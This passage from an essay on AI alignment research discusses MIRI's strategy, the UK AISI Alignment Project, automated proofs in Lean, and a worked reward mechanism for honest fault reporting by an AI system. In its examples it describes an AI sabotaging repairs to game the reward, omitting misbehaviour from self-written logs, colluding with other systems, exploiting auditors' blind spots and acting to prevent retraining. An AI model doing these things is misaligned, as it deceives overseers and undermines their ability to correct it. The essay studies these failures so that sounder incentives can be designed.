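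In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new projects, hoping to develop foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the usual training method. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this work had "largely failed". He did not know whether his team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

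MIRI describes the abandoned projects as "engineering-heavy", and the same update praised some of its mathematical work, which suggests that dropping them was not an admission that formal theory had failed. The work it praised included infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. To see why such a framework might be useful, suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but an observer considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads at random 40 percent of the time or that it does so 60 percent of the time. If she initially considers them equally likely and applies Bayes's theorem, each head followed by a tail returns her to where she started. After a million tosses she still can't predict the next one. Any AI system that reasons about a world more complicated than its hypotheses could have a similar problem.

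MIRI (2024) later gave a broader verdict, saying in a strategy update that the whole field, "including at MIRI", had made little progress relative to what was needed. It put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, saying that she thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and wanted more of it to be empirical. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original lines of attack on the problem, many with similar backgrounds. The failure of so few people is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble, and a good reason to invite people with other backgrounds.

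MIRI's defenders think the early theory succeeded. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, Duncan Sabien, gave his personal opinion that Agent Foundations had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He called a later research push the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing. His case for Agent Foundations is a version of Lazear's market test. When people use an idea, that shows they find it helpful for thinking about agents, but it doesn't show that trained systems behave as the idea implies.

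Outsiders also had little chance to test the later work, because MIRI kept most of it private for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. That fear may have been reasonable, but the secrecy meant that specialists in neural networks could not point out any false assumptions, and outsiders cannot easily choose between Soares's three explanations.

Critics in the same discussion quoted a review by Clara Collier, who wrote that Yudkowsky had been highly sceptical of neural networks for years and had since admitted the mistake. Sabien replied that his argument never depended on which kind of AI came first, since any sufficiently powerful system would be hard to align. That may be a fair defence of the warning, but it is weaker for the 2017 projects, because foundations that avoid gradient descent help only if someone builds powerful AI on them before someone else builds it with gradient descent.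 Soares gave lack of time as one reason for stopping.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI took nearly the opposite approach to MIRI's closed research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund that publishes its questions and sorts them by academic discipline. In an earlier research agenda, UK AISI said it hoped to restate gaps in alignment as well-defined problems within existing fields and then pay experts who had never worked on alignment to solve them.

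The fund began with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60. By then governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 a project.

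One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will study how to design rules and incentives around AI systems. They will also examine what happens when a designer can make one party forget, which employers can't do to their staff. Another grant went to the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to replace the usual training methods with one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution and plan to test it at a meaningful scale.

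UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which invites economists into alignment, is unusually frank about which assumptions might fail. It cites a result that Gabriel Carroll published in 2015 about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do. To illustrate, suppose the shop owner gives her manager a quarter of the takings. If he works hard, the shop takes $800 a week on average, so he earns $200 for effort that costs him $100 and is $100 better off. He will choose an option she doesn't know about only if it leaves him at least as well off, so he must still earn at least $100. The shop must then take at least $400, of which she keeps at least $300. Carroll showed that paying a fixed share is the best contract for an employer who wants this kind of guarantee.

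The guarantee fails if the manager can do serious damage. Suppose he could bring in $500 a week with no effort by selling customers' card details, which would eventually cost the owner $50,000 in court. He would earn $125 and prefer this to hard work. Carroll assumed that no such action exists. UK AISI points out that nobody should assume this about an AI system, and asks economists to find the best arrangement without it.

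A newcomer who starts from this question already knows something she might otherwise have taken years to discover. But a few people at UK AISI have done much of the work of defining the problems for everyone. If they have described a problem wrongly, several teams could solve the wrong problem without noticing. The institute reduces this risk by also welcoming projects on questions it did not list, and by offering grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss their work with.

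The grant announcement describes plans, not results, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works. The debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is the kind of result the institute wants, but it came before the grants. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### When proofs become cheap

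Both institutions made their plans when proving a theorem took a skilled person a long time. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI systems are already very good at this work and will keep getting better. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step.

Irving thinks alignment theory will be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check proofs, so developers can train an AI system to write them without a person judging each one. He imagines theorists choosing definitions while machines propose conjectures and prove them or find counterexamples, which would make what he calls "definitional creativity" the scarce skill.

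A checked proof guarantees only that the theorem follows from the definitions as written. Suppose a developer defines an honest system as one whose reports always match its activity log, and an AI system proves that a certain model meets this definition. If the model also writes the log, it can satisfy the definition by omitting its misbehaviour from both the log and its reports, and a proof checker such as Lean would still accept the proof.

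One could conclude instead that formal work becomes more valuable when proofs are easier to produce. Proving large programs correct has taken too much labour for engineers to do it often, and theorists have had to choose one definition and keep it for months. In an invitation on Lean Zulip (2025), a discussion site for users of Lean, UK AISI listed two uses for their skills: securing the software AI safety depends on, and checking mathematical results about safety.

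The two views are compatible. Suppose a theoretical project takes ten weeks, eight for proofs and two for definitions. If machines do the proofs instantly, the theorist can finish five projects in the same time. Her output is worth more, and all her remaining work is on definitions. But if the specialist who checks her models against real systems still needs ten weeks for each, four of every five projects go unchecked. Automating proofs will make alignment research faster only if people can also test the mappings between models and real systems faster. Otherwise, it will produce more and more correct theorems that may not describe any real system.

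*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, gives reasons for caution about using AI systems to do the checking as well, even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers also train AI systems to win human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

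Combining the evidence is one such task. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but they could all miss it one time in ten if they tend to miss the same flaws, perhaps because the same model designed them. As *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, a safety assessment can be wrong in this way even when every piece of evidence is right. Lean could check the multiplication, but deciding whether to multiply requires knowing how the tests were built.

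### Paying an AI system to tell the truth

An imagined case shows what a careful newcomer could do. A firm uses an AI system to repair programs and worries that some repairs contain hidden faults. A game theorist proposes that the system report, after each repair, the probability *p* that it is faulty. Engineers then audit some repairs at random. For each audited repair, the system receives a reward of

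1 − (*p* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the auditors find a fault and 0 if they don't. If the system believes there is a 30 percent chance that they will, its average reward for reporting 0.3 is

1 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.79.

If it claims to be certain that the repair is sound, it gets only 0.70 on average. One can prove that the truthful report is always best. Before the theorist offers the firm this theorem, she should list its assumptions and sort them into Musgrave's types.

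| Assumption | Type | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding reports to whole percentages makes no difference | Negligibility | Rounding 0.304 to 0.30 costs the system 0.000016 on average |
| Auditors find every fault | Negligibility if they miss very few, otherwise domain | If they miss half, the best report for a 30 percent risk is 15 percent |
| The system can't affect whether the repair is faulty | Domain | It can earn more by sabotage |
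| The system maximizes its expected reward | Heuristic | Training may produce some other habit of reporting |

The third assumption is false because the system wrote the repair. If it deliberately breaks the program in a way the auditors will find, and reports a fault with certainty, it gets the full reward of 1. If it repairs the program honestly and reports its uncertainty honestly, it gets 0.79. The game theorist can fix this by adding a bonus for repairs that pass the audit. In this example, any bonus above 0.3 gives the honest repair the higher total reward, since 0.79 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 1. She could also have a second system write the reports, but she would then have to assume that the two don't collude. UK AISI's agenda lists collusion as an open problem, partly because AI systems may be able to show each other their code and so make more credible promises than people can.

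The fourth assumption is reasonable for a first draft, provided she later relaxes it. In most economic models, people's aims stay fixed while they respond to incentives. UK AISI notes that training can change an AI system's aims in response to what it has done, and that a system that knows this may act to prevent the change.

Next, she should name an observation that would make her give up the mapping. She has mapped *p* to what the system believes about the fault, but the reward depends only on what auditors find. She could ask an engineer to plant 200 faults of a kind that auditors usually miss. Suppose the trained system finds 150 of them in a separate exercise where its answers earn no reward. If its rewarded reports give those 150 an average fault probability of 5 percent, it is predicting what auditors will find and not reporting what it can tell about the repairs. She should write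 down before the test what figure would count as failure. She should also run the test on a copy of the system that never received the reward. If that copy reports just as accurately, she can't credit the accuracy to her mechanism, just as a test for addiction that also finds milk addictive is weak evidence about cigarettes.

Finally, she needs a specialist to attack the proposal, preferably someone who has trained models on programming tasks and watched them cheat. The firm should pay this person for the problems they find, whatever happens to the mechanism. The specialist might know of problems that don't follow from the algebra. For example, Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent and gets worse at Go. A system that always faces the same auditors could learn their blind spots in the same way, so the firm should change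 auditors. Work by David Africa at UK AISI also found that training models to be consistent can accidentally make their written reasoning less legible. If the firm's engineers rely on that reasoning to catch misconduct, the new reward could do more harm than good.

The mechanism might still be useful in a narrower form. If an audit is reliable but takes an engineer a day, the firm can audit one repair in twenty, chosen after the system has reported, and use the reports to decide which of the others need attention. The firm would have little use for the mechanism to check whether the system had deleted tests, because a simple program can compare the files. It also shouldn't rely on the mechanism for faults that no auditor can find, even though those are the faults it most wants to hear about.

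### What recruiters should ask for

Resolution is looking for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists as well as engineers, and universities and governments will want the same people. The theorems a candidate had proved used to be good evidence of ability and persistence. They will be weaker evidence as machines write more of the proofs, and they never showed that the candidate could tell whether a theorem applied.

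A recruiter could instead give her the reward formula above and an hour to find ways the system might exploit it. Confirming that truthful reporting is optimal would not be enough, since a machine can do that. The recruiter could also ask her to describe how she once changed a model because of a specialist's objection. Her own proposal should include a page stating the mapping, the assumptions most likely to fail and the result that would make her withdraw it.

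Funders should pay for engineers to test a theorist's assumptions on real models, as well as for the theory. A tenth of the average Alignment Project grant, £45,000, would buy several months of an engineer's time. Funders should also reward theorists who report that an approach can't work. Irving points out that complexity theorists already honour such results, and some of the best known in their field show that whole families of methods cannot settle its central question. A young theorist who expects credit for such results in alignment has less reason to defend a mapping that an engineer has just shown to fail.
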